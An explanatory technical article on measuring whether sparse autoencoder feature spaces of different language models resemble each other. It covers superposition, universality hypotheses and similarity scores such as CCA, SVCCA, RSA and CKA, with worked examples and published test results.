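# Similarity of sparse autoencoder feature spaces across language models

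## What a feature space is and why two models' spaces are compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand, called features. Each feature has a direction in the space of the model's activity, and these directions, with the angles and distances between them, make up a feature space. Since 2024, researchers have asked whether the feature spaces of different language models resemble one another as wholes. For example, if the feature for January lies near the feature for March and far from the feature for anger in one model, is the same true in another? This question is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network compute.

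### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Pythia-70m, a small open model, has 6 layers and activations of 512 numbers, while Google's Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers and activations of 3,584 numbers. The comparisons mostly use activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

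Many neurons, the individual units inside a layer, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes them hard to interpret individually. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

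The usual explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in a tiny network trained to pass five features through two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Reading a feature along one direction also picks up some of its neighbours, but features that are rarely active are rarely active at the same time. Larger spaces also have far more room, because although n dimensions hold only n directions at right angles, the number of nearly perpendicular directions they can hold grows exponentially with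 n.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of three features in a plane. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are 120° apart, so every pair has an inner product of −1/2. If one feature is active with strength t, the readings along the three arrows are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the feature exactly. If all three features are equally active, the arrows cancel, and no method of reading can distinguish this from no feature being active.

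Superposition and polysemantic neurons are different things, though. If two features are at right angles, each on its own neuron, rotating the pair by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features. The features are still at right angles, and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues stress that a neuron's responses depend on the choice of axes, while the inner products between feature directions do not.

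Researchers dispute whether superposition is what makes neurons hard to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) replied to Cammarata with measurements on 23 open models. In these measurements, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but the number they need rises about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma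 3 model to the largest.

If Cammarata is right, part of the original reason for using SAEs no longer holds. Comparing feature spaces would still make sense, because the residual stream has no neurons of its own. Nothing in its construction makes one coordinate axis more meaningful than any other direction, so interpreting it requires looking for directions anyway.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

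Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to apply SAEs to language models. An SAE takes in an activation x and works in two steps. The encoder computes

z = σ(Wx + b)

where W is a matrix with one row for each feature, b is a vector of offsets, and σ is a rule that turns most of the results into zeros. The vector z lists how strongly each feature is active on this token. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

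x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of D is one feature's decoder vector, the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation when it is active. The rebuilt activation x̂ is therefore a sum of a few decoder vectors, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant c. In the basic version, training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The right-hand term penalises activity by adding up the feature strengths. Raising α leaves fewer features active but makes the copy worse. Shu and colleagues point out that with no penalty, the SAE could reproduce its input without separating any features.

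SAEs have many more features than the activation has dimensions. The ones that the research group EleutherAI trained on Pythia-70m have 32,768 features for 512 dimensions, or 64 for each. The common versions differ mainly in σ:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest of the sparsity to the penalty, which also pushes down the strengths of features that stay active.
- TopK keeps the K largest values on each token and sets all others to zero, so it needs no penalty.
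- JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, which training finds separately for each feature.

The feature space is the matrix D, treated as a set of directions. If the decoder vectors all have length 1, the matrix of their inner products (the Gram matrix) gives the cosine of the angle between each pair of features.

D describes an SAE and only indirectly a model. Whoever trains the SAE sets the number of features in advance, so 32,768 columns are not evidence that the model has 32,768 concepts. Shi and colleagues call these units latents instead of features because it is not yet known whether they match anything the model itself uses. Even when two SAEs differ only in their seed, the random starting point of training, many of their features differ.

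### Same features, same text, same relations

Saying that two models "have the same features" could mean that their individual features match, so that each feature in one model's SAE has a counterpart in the other's that represents the same concept. It could also mean that the features fire on the same text. Researchers check this by running the same tokens through both models and computing the activation correlation, which is high when the strengths of two features rise and fall together. Or it could mean that the features have the same relations to one another, whatever each feature is like on its own.

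Features whose activations correlate can still represent different things. A feature for Tuesday and a feature for weekdays in general will correlate well on a text that mentions no day but Tuesday. Features that fire together may also be arranged differently in their respective spaces. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) mentions sets of paired features with a mean activation correlation of around 0.6 whose arrangements scored only about 0.03 for similarity, on a scale that runs to 1.

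### Strong, weak and analogous universality

The universality hypothesis holds that different models learn similar features and circuits (features and the weights that link them) when they train on similar tasks. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two versions of it. Under strong universality, all models with similar training end up with the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they share underlying principles, but each model implements them with its own somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

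They tested both on a task simple enough to understand completely, in which a network receives two elements of a mathematical group and has to give their product. Clock arithmetic is the easiest example. To add a and b on a clock with 113 hours, a network can turn the numbers into rotations by 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, perform one after the other, and read off the resulting hour. The frequency k can be any whole number from 1 to 56. For other groups, matrices replace the rotations, and mathematicians call each suitable family of matrices an irreducible representation.

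Chughtai and colleagues analyzed networks of two architectures, trained on seven groups with four seeds each, and found this algorithm in all of them. They also trained networks with 50 seeds on the group of permutations of five objects, keeping the data and architecture the same. These networks did not all use the same representations, and although the most common number was two, some used more. This is good evidence for weak universality and against strong universality, at least in small networks doing algebra, but Chughtai and colleagues did not study language models.

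Lan and colleagues proposed a version of universality for SAEs, called analogous feature universality. Under this hypothesis, even if the SAEs of different models learn different features, their feature spaces are similar up to rotation. Earlier work on the shapes that features form partly motivated the proposal. For instance, features for the months lie in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B.

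Lan and colleagues consider their hypothesis, analogous feature universality, closer to weak universality than to strong, but the match is loose. Two of the algebra networks that run the same algorithm on different numbers of representations satisfy weak universality, but no rotation would map all of one network's features onto the other's. So weak universality could hold for language models even if analogous feature universality did not.

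The hypothesis is also weaker than its name suggests. Lan and colleagues expect only parts of the spaces to match. They count two features as analogous if the features activate together and belong to spaces whose similarity is statistically significant, meaning higher than random pairings of the same features produce. A similarity score can be significant and still be low. They also outline a stricter definition, which requires a mapping between the spaces to preserve relations such as distance, but they do not apply it.

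### Unknown order and unknown orientation

Lan and colleagues use a right triangle to explain two obstacles to comparing feature spaces. Each corner represents a feature. One model's triangle has corners A, B and C, and the other's has corners X, Y and Z, where A corresponds to X, B to Y and C to Z. The triangles have the same side lengths, with AB = XY = 3, AC = XZ = 4 and BC = YZ = 5.

An SAE lists its features in arbitrary order. Suppose two SAEs' features form identical triangles, but one lists the corners as B, C, A and the other as Z, X, Y. The distances from each corner to the next, ending back at the first, are 5, 4, 3 in one list and 4, 3, 5 in the other, so a row-by-row comparison fails even though the triangles match. With three corners, one could overcome this permutation obstacle by trying all six orders, but that is infeasible with 32,768 features, some of which may have no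 partner at all.

Lan and colleagues therefore pair each feature of one SAE with the feature of the other whose activations on the same text correlate most highly with its own. They then use these pairs to compare the relations among features in the two spaces. The test is not circular, because the pairing does not depend on how the decoder vectors are arranged. But a low score is hard to interpret, since the spaces may differ or the pairing may be bad.

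Even when every pair is right, the two spaces may still differ by a rotation. One model's triangle may have corners at (0,0), (3,0) and (0,4), and the other's at (0,0), (0,3) and (−4,0). The second triangle is the first after a quarter turn, so all the distances agree even though two of the three corners have different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues explain that orientation is arbitrary in a space without special axes, because applying an invertible linear map to the vectors and the inverse map to the weights that read them leaves the model's computation unchanged.

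Comparing only quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as distances or inner products within each space, avoids this problem. It also works when the spaces have different numbers of dimensions. A decoder vector has 512 numbers for Pythia-70m and 768 for Pythia-160m, so the angle between the two is undefined, but a distance within either space is a single number that can be compared with a distance in the other.

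Besides rotating a space, an invertible map can stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes distances but not what the model computes. Whether a similarity score should also ignore stretching is a choice, and the standard measures differ on it.

### Why the answer matters

Much of the interest in comparing feature spaces is practical. Interpretability research is laborious, and much of it uses small models. Chughtai and colleagues argue that if universality holds, findings from small models will carry over to the large ones people use, and that if it fails, the field should focus on automated methods that work directly on large models. Matching feature spaces would also help researchers reuse steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If two spaces agree up to a known rotation, the same rotation should turn one model's steering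 vector into a usable one for the other.

There are signs that different models can share an SAE. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a single SAE trained on activations from four model families (Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3) and then applied to a fifth, OLMo, without retraining. It left 10.6% of the variance unexplained on OLMo, compared with 13.2% to 14.5% on the four training families. But adapters had first mapped the activations into a common space, and the errors were measured in that space. The result shows that models can be brought into a shared format, but not that their own feature spaces already match up to a rotation.

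The other reason to compare feature spaces is theoretical. If separately trained networks arrange their features alike, that bears on claims that networks converge on common concepts, such as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Lan and colleagues rightly do not claim convergence, because convergence is a trend and a similarity between two finished models does not show one. Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m were trained on the same text and share a tokenizer, so a match between them is much weaker evidence for concepts that any network would find than a match between models with little in common.

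## How the similarity of two spaces is scored: CCA, SVCCA, RSA and CKA

To score the similarity of two feature spaces, researchers start with two matrices, X and Y, that have the same number of rows. Each row of X must describe the same thing as the corresponding row of Y. The columns need not correspond, and the two matrices can have different numbers of them. In earlier work on neural networks, each row is usually an input, such as an image, and each column is a neuron. In comparisons of SAE feature spaces, each row is a feature, containing the coordinates of its decoder vector. The formulas are the same in both cases. Most of them assume that every column has a mean of zero, which can be arranged by subtracting each column's mean from its entries.

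An example with four features in a plane shows how far the measures can disagree:

| Feature | X | X turned by 90° | Y (turned, then stretched) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, −3) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The features form a square in X. Rotating the square preserves all distances and angles. Stretching the rotated square to three times its height makes it a tall diamond, in which features 1 and 3 are three times as far apart as features 2 and 4.

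### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method for relating two sets of measurements made on the same cases. *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* (Hotelling, 1936) introduced it with examples such as marksmen firing side by side in the same wind, and people given both mental tests and physical measurements. Hotelling wanted relations that do not depend on how each set is expressed. For example, a person's shoulder height and the distance from shoulder to crown carry the same information as shoulder height and total height, so replacing one pair with the other should not change its relation to other variables.

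CCA looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as highly as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all weights w and v

It then looks for the next best pair of sums, with the condition that they do not correlate with the earlier ones, and continues until the narrower matrix has no directions left. This produces a list of canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, …, ρₚ, each between 0 and 1. The usual score is their mean:

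CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

Nobody has to search for the weights by trial and error. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, explain that the correlations are the singular values of the matrix

Σ_X^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_Y^(−1/2)

where Σ_X and Σ_Y hold the covariances within each set of columns and Σ_XY holds the covariances between the sets. (The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions.) The two outer terms rescale each space until it varies equally in every direction. This is the step at which CCA loses all information about stretching.

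In the example, the columns of X are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), and the columns of Y are (0, −1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −3, 0). Y's second column is three times X's first, so they correlate perfectly. Y's first column is X's second with the signs reversed, so they also correlate perfectly once one is given a weight of −1. Both canonical correlations are therefore 1, and CCA gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The matrix formula gives the same score. The inner products between the columns of X and Y are 6 and −2 for the matching pairs and 0 for the others. Dividing each by the product of its two columns' lengths gives 6/(√2 × √18) = 1 and −2/(√2 × √2) = −1 for the matching pairs, so the singular values are both 1.

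The list of correlations can be combined into a score in more than one way. Hotelling used their product, which is zero if any direction has no match. Studies of neural networks average either the correlations or their squares. If every correlation is 0.6, the mean is 0.6 but the mean square is 0.36, so CCA scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same average.

### SVCCA and projection weighting

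CCA gives equal weight to directions in which the data varies a lot and directions in which it hardly varies. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) proposed fixing this drawback by removing the low-variance directions before computing CCA. It gave some evidence that these directions matter little. In a network trained to classify small images, 25 well-chosen directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 dimensions of a layer.

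SVCCA, short for singular vector canonical correlation analysis, works as follows:

1. Find the main directions of each matrix by singular value decomposition, and keep the strongest until they account for 99% of the variance.
2. Apply CCA to what remains of the two matrices.
3. Average the canonical correlations.

Raghu and colleagues use three spaces to show why SVCCA removes low-variance directions before applying CCA. Space A has 50 dimensions. B has 200, of which 50 align perfectly with A and 150 are noise. C also has 200, of which 50 align perfectly with A and 150 carry other useful information. CCA gives the same result for A with B as for A with C. If the noise is weak, SVCCA reduces B to 50 dimensions but leaves C at 200. The score is still 1 in both cases, because it is averaged over the dimensions of the smaller space, so only the number of directions kept distinguishes B from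 C. Two spaces can therefore have a perfect SVCCA score even if one matches only part of the other. This matters when the models differ in size, as Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m do.

In the four-feature example, Y's long axis accounts for 90% of its variance and its short axis for 10%. Keeping 99% of the variance requires both axes, so SVCCA gives a score of 1, as CCA does. A 90% cutoff would remove Y's short axis, but the score would still be 1 because the remaining direction has a perfect match in X.

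SVCCA ignores fewer transformations than CCA. Stretching a space unevenly can lift a weak direction above the cutoff or push another below it, which changes the input to CCA. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that SVCCA ignores an invertible linear map only if the same directions are kept. Rotations and uniform scaling never change which directions are kept.

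Morcos and colleagues preferred to keep every direction and weight it by importance. They compared layers partway through training with the same layers at the end, and found that many canonical correlations went on changing long after the network's performance had settled. The 100 directions that stabilised early stayed stable, while the 100 least stable ones kept drifting. If the drifting directions are noise, a plain mean underestimates how similar two networks are. Projection-weighted CCA replaces it with

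PWCCA = α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + … + αₚρₚ

where the weights add up to 1, and each αᵢ is proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|. Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum that CCA found in X, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X. A direction that accounts for much of X therefore gets a large weight. If one direction has weight 0.9 and correlation 1, and another has weight 0.1 and correlation 0.2, the plain mean is 0.6 and the weighted one 0.92.

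The weights come from X alone, so exchanging X and Y can change the score. Rotating X can also change it, because the formula sums absolute values over the columns of X, which depend on the choice of axes. This is a drawback for the residual stream, whose axes have no special meaning. In the example, every correlation is 1, so PWCCA gives 1 whatever the weights are.

### Representational similarity analysis

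Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to test computational models against recordings of brain activity, but it was unclear which unit of a model should correspond to which recorded cell or small volume of a brain scan. RSA avoids this problem by measuring how different the responses to each pair of stimuli are, separately in the brain and in the model, and then comparing the two tables of differences. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, note that the same method can compare one individual or species with another, or brain activity with behaviour.

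With Euclidean distances, the version most relevant here, the table for X contains

dᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

for every pair of rows. For n rows there are n(n − 1)/2 different distances. The score is the correlation between the distances in X and those in Y, usually Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each number with its position in the order from smallest to largest. Tied numbers share the average of their positions.

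Four features have six distances:

| Pair of features | Distance in X | Rank in X | Distance in Y | Rank in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1 | √2 each | 2.5 each | √10 each | 3.5 each |
| 1–3 | 2 | 5.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 2–4 | 2 | 5.5 | 2 | 1 |

The mean rank is 3.5 in both spaces. In X, the four neighbouring pairs lie 1 below the mean and the two opposite pairs lie 2 above it. In Y, the neighbouring pairs lie at the mean, pair 1–3 lies 2.5 above it and pair 2–4 lies 2.5 below. Multiplying each pair's two deviations and adding the products gives 4 × (−1 × 0) + 2 × 2.5 + 2 × (−2.5) = 0, so the correlation is 0.

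RSA gives a score of 0 to two spaces that CCA treats as identical, partly because RSA compares the ranks of distances, which can change suddenly. Below a stretch of √3 (about 1.73), neighbours are still the closest pairs in Y and RSA gives 0.98. Above √3, features 2 and 4 become the closest pair, and the score falls to 0 and stays there. With an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the distances, the threefold stretch gives about 0.32. A low RSA score on a handful of features can therefore depend on a few changes of order, though this matters less with thousands of features.

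RSA is a family of measures that differ in their choice of two functions. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), describes an inner function that compares rows within a space and an outer function that compares the resulting tables. According to the survey, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used Pearson correlation for the inner function and Spearman correlation for the outer one.

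The measure used in RSA's inner step affects which transformations RSA ignores. Rotating a space preserves Euclidean distances but can change Pearson correlations between rows, because these are computed after subtracting the average of each row's coordinates, and that average depends on the axes. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a Pearson correlation of −1. Rotating them by 45° turns one into (0.71, 0.71), and the correlation becomes undefined because that row's coordinates are equal. Lan and colleagues mention both Pearson correlation and Euclidean distance when describing their inner step, so it is not entirely clear which they used. The difference may be small in practice. If the coordinates of each decoder vector average close to zero, the Pearson correlation is almost equal to the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which rotation does not change.

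### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares inner products instead of distances. Machine-learning researchers had used it since the early 2000s to compare kernels, which are functions that measure the similarity of two data points. Kornblith and colleagues proposed using it to compare neural networks in 2019, and noted that its simplest version, linear CKA, is the same as the RV coefficient, a statistic from the 1970s. A version with a nonlinear kernel gave similar results in most of their experiments.

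Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ be the Gram matrices, the tables of inner products between all pairs of rows. Linear CKA is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

with each sum running over all entries. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, describe this as measuring the angle between the two Gram matrices. If one treats each table as a single long vector, CKA is the cosine of the angle between them.

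In X, each feature has an inner product of 1 with itself, −1 with the opposite feature and 0 with its neighbours. In Y, these numbers are 9, −9 and 0 for features 1 and 3, but 1, −1 and 0 for features 2 and 4. Each of these two groups fills four entries of the table, so:

- Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ = 4 × 9 + 4 × 1 = 40
- Σ Kᵢⱼ² = 8 × 1 = 8
- Σ Lᵢⱼ² = 4 × 81 + 4 × 1 = 328

CKA is therefore 40/√(8 × 328) = 40/51.2, or about 0.78.

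Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA resembles a version of CCA that weights each direction in proportion to the variance it explains. In the example, the main directions of X and Y match perfectly, so CCA gives 1, but their sizes differ, so CKA is lower. X has sums of squares of 2 and 2 along its two main directions, while Y has 18 and 2. The CKA score of 0.78 is the cosine of the angle between the lists (2, 2) and (18, 2). Stretching Y further in the same direction never brings this cosine below about 0.71, so in this example a stretch lowers CKA much less than it lowers RSA.

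CKA and RSA are closer relatives than these scores suggest. Kang and colleagues cite a 2024 result that RSA becomes equivalent to CKA with an extra centering step. One can see why by writing out a squared distance:

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖xⱼ‖² − 2⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩

Subtracting the mean of every row and column from the table of squared distances removes the two terms that each depend on only one feature. This leaves −2 times the centered Gram matrix, and the factor of −2 doesn't affect the score if both tables have it. The example gives 0 for one measure and 0.78 for the other because RSA usually omits this centering and correlates ranks.

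### Which differences should count?

Turning X without stretching it leaves its distances and its Gram matrix unchanged, so all five measures give 1. They differ on the stretch:

| Measure | Changes to a space that never affect the score | Turned only | Turned and stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | any invertible linear map, shifts | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA | rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | 1 | 1 |
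| Projection-weighted CCA | uniform scaling, shifts | 1 | 1 |
| RSA (Euclidean, Spearman) | rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | 1 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | 1 | 0.78 |

(Reflections count as rotations here.)

Raghu and colleagues argue that a score should ignore every invertible map because such a map need not change a network's output. Kornblith and colleagues agree about the output but argue that such a map can change training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, learns fastest along the directions in which its data varies most. Stretching the activations therefore changes what a network is likely to learn, while rotating them does not, at least if the random starting weights favour no direction. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained from different seeds agree on the directions in which their activations vary most. A score that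 ignores the amount of variation gives this agreement no extra weight, so it cannot distinguish two networks that match only in their high-variance directions from two that match only in their low-variance ones.

Their reply seems even stronger for SAEs. The reconstruction loss is a squared distance, so stretching an axis increases the loss from errors along it, which pushes training to devote more features to that axis. Analogous feature universality is also the claim that feature spaces match up to a rotation. X and Y do not, yet SVCCA gives them a perfect score. A high SVCCA score is therefore evidence for a weaker claim, that some linear map aligns the main directions of the two spaces. RSA and CKA test the rotation claim more directly. The weaker claim could still be enough for some practical purposes, since multiplying a steering vector by a general matrix is no harder than rotating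 it.

### Features in the rows, or inputs

In all the earlier work on neural networks described above, the rows are inputs, so matching them only requires running the same images or sentences through both networks. The order of the neurons does not matter, since reordering columns is a kind of rotation.

Lan and colleagues instead put features in the rows, by transposing each SAE's decoder matrix. Unlike the earlier scores, theirs describe relations among features rather than inputs. Since SAEs list their features in arbitrary order, they have to pair the rows before computing a score.

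A wrong pairing can sharply lower the score of two identical spaces. In the example, the turned square scores 1 on every measure. Swapping its first two rows lowers CCA and CKA to 0.5 and RSA to −0.5.

A score of 0.5 looks respectable, even though half of the pairing is wrong. There are 24 ways to order the four rows. Eight of them rotate or reflect the square, so they score 1, and the other 16 score the same as the swap. A random order therefore scores 0.67 on average under CCA and CKA, and 0 under RSA. Such an average is called a shuffled baseline, and a score means little without one. Lan and colleagues compute theirs by pairing the features at random many times, following Kriegeskorte and colleagues. With thousands of features, the baseline falls close to zero.

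Decoder matrices also differ from activations in that their vectors may all have length 1, which affects the scores. In that case, the diamond in the example cannot occur, because rescaling its four vectors to length 1 turns it back into the square, and RSA and CKA return to 1. The stretch would show up only in features that lie between the axes. It would move a feature at 45° to about 72°, for example. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, so ranking the distances is equivalent to ranking the angles.

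The argument for dropping weak directions doesn't automatically apply to decoder matrices either. Raghu and colleagues had reasons to treat low-variance directions in activations as noise. In a decoder matrix, the features differ little from one another along such a direction. It could be noise or a part of the space that only a few specialised features use.

The alternative is to compare the SAEs' activations. Running the same tokens through both models and their SAEs gives one matrix per SAE, with a row for each token and a column for each feature. Each entry is the feature's strength on that token. The features do not need to be paired, because matching rows represent the same token and the order of the columns does not matter. Features without a partner can stay in the comparison, whereas the decoder method has to leave them out or pair them badly.

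Kornblith and colleagues point out that the numerator of the CKA formula, Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, equals the sum of the squared inner products between every column of X and every column of Y. When the columns are features' strengths, these inner products measure how much a feature of one SAE rises and falls with a feature of the other. A high score then means that the two SAEs respond to the same text in similar ways, but it does not show that their decoder vectors are arranged alike. Features that fire often and strongly also dominate the score, whereas rare and common features have equally long vectors in a decoder matrix whose vectors all have length 1.

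Comparing SAE activations also takes a lot of text. For Pythia, Lan and colleagues used about 30,000 tokens to pair features from SAEs with 32,768 features each. That may be enough for pairing, but a CCA comparison of the full activation matrices would have fewer tokens than features. Kornblith and colleagues prove that in this case, a measure unchanged by invertible linear maps, such as CCA, can give the same score to very different representations.

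## How these measures failed and held up on ordinary network activations

Researchers tested these measures on raw activations for years before anyone used them on SAE features. In some of those tests, the right answer was known in advance. For instance, if two networks differ only in their random seed, layer 5 of one should resemble the other's layer 5 more than the other's layer 9.

### Too few rows

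A measure that is unchanged by every invertible linear map, such as CCA, can't distinguish two spaces that have at least as many dimensions as there are rows of data. Kornblith and colleagues proved this for two matrices of the same size in which no row is a weighted sum of the other rows in its matrix.

1. Extend X to a square matrix X′ by adding p − n rows that are at right angles to all the existing ones and independent of one another. X′ is then invertible.
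2. Extend Y to Y′ in the same way.
3. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
4. The top n rows of that equation are XA = Y.

So some invertible map turns X into Y, whatever the two contain. If a measure's scores don't change under such maps, it must give X and Y the same score against any third space, and it must give X against Y the same score as Y against itself. With two features in a plane, for example, a linear map can turn any two non-parallel arrows into any other non-parallel pair. Rotations can't do this because they preserve distances, so the result doesn't apply to RSA and CKA.

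Subtracting the column means removes one dimension, so CCA on centered matrices already gives 1 at a width of n − 1. For a group of 100 SAE features in a 512-dimensional space, the width is far above this threshold of 99.

CCA gives inflated scores long before the width gets that high. Each column of a centered matrix is a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions. Say that X's columns span d₁ of these dimensions and Y's columns span d₂, with both numbers below n. If X and Y are unrelated, a direction in X's part has on average a fraction d₂/(n − 1) of its squared length inside Y's part. Adding this up over d₁ perpendicular directions gives d₁d₂/(n − 1), the expected sum of the squared canonical correlations. The number of correlations is the smaller of d₁ and d₂, so their mean square at chance is

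max(d₁, d₂)/(n − 1)

With 3,000 rows and a width of 2,304 (that of Google's Gemma-2-2B), the mean squared correlation expected by chance is 2,304/2,999, or about 0.77. Most of this agreement is unavoidable, because two 2,304-dimensional subspaces of a 2,999-dimensional space must share at least 1,609 dimensions. At least that many of the 2,304 correlations therefore equal 1 whatever the data. The mean of the unsquared correlations is higher, since squaring a number between 0 and 1 never raises it. Lowering the chance level to 0.1 would take about 23,000 rows.

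### Finding the same layer in a retrained network

Kornblith and colleagues also proposed a practical test, which they ran on ten copies of a small image classifier trained from different seeds. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer of another copy and checked whether it was the corresponding one. They repeated the test on ten English-to-German translation models, which are transformers, like today's language models. The table gives the percentage of correct matches. For the translation models, it uses activations taken just after a sublayer's output is added to the running total, the point most like the residual stream that SAEs are usually applied to.

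| Measure | Image network | Translation model |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean square | 10.6 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 75.9 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |
| CKA with a nonlinear kernel, medium width | 99.1 | 98.1 |

Random guessing would pick the right layer about 11% of the time on the image network and 8% on the translation model. On the image network, only CKA did well. The mean CCA correlation did worse than guessing, so it must have systematically rated wrong layers as more similar. Changing SVCCA's cutoff didn't improve its results.

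For the translation models, however, CCA beat linear CKA. Part of the reason may be that Kornblith and colleagues used 75,804 tokens as rows, far more than the models have dimensions, which puts CCA's chance level close to zero. The translation result is closer to the case of SAEs than the image result is, and it doesn't support the claim, often made by citing the image result, that CCA is generally worse.

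In the translation models, attention and feed-forward sublayers scale their features differently, and this pattern recurs across seeds. CKA detects it, but CCA misses it, giving identical scores before and after the scaling step.

### Checking scores against behaviour

The layer test assumes that networks with different seeds are essentially the same. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, wanted a firmer standard. They argued that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity). Besides CKA and CCA, they tested an older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance. It rotates one matrix until it lies as close as possible to the other, then measures the distance that remains:

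min ‖B − RA‖², over all rotations R

Much of this work used BERT, a family of language models from 2018. Projection-weighted CCA failed on specificity because it placed layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of a copy with a different random seed than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better, since it could separate the copy's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same network. Procrustes could only separate layers that were four or five apart.

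CKA failed a test of sensitivity. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, weakest first, until, by each measure, the damaged layer was further from the original than a copy trained with another seed would be. They also tracked how accurately a simple classifier could read a sentence's sentiment from the layer. Accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%. Projection-weighted CCA reached the threshold when about 55% of the components were gone and accuracy was 75%. Procrustes reached it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%, and CKA at 97%, with accuracy at 63%.

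Ding and colleagues explain this using two spaces that have the same main directions but different sizes along them. CCA ignores the sizes. Procrustes adds up the squared differences between them. CKA multiplies their squares, so a direction along which both spaces are ten times larger contributes 10,000 times as much. A high CKA score can therefore mean that only a few strong directions agree.

They then took the best-performing network or layer in each of several collections and asked whether the others performed worse the further they were from it. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would be perfect:

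| What varied | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Reading sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted directions | Reading sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences built to mislead | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both training seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both training seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

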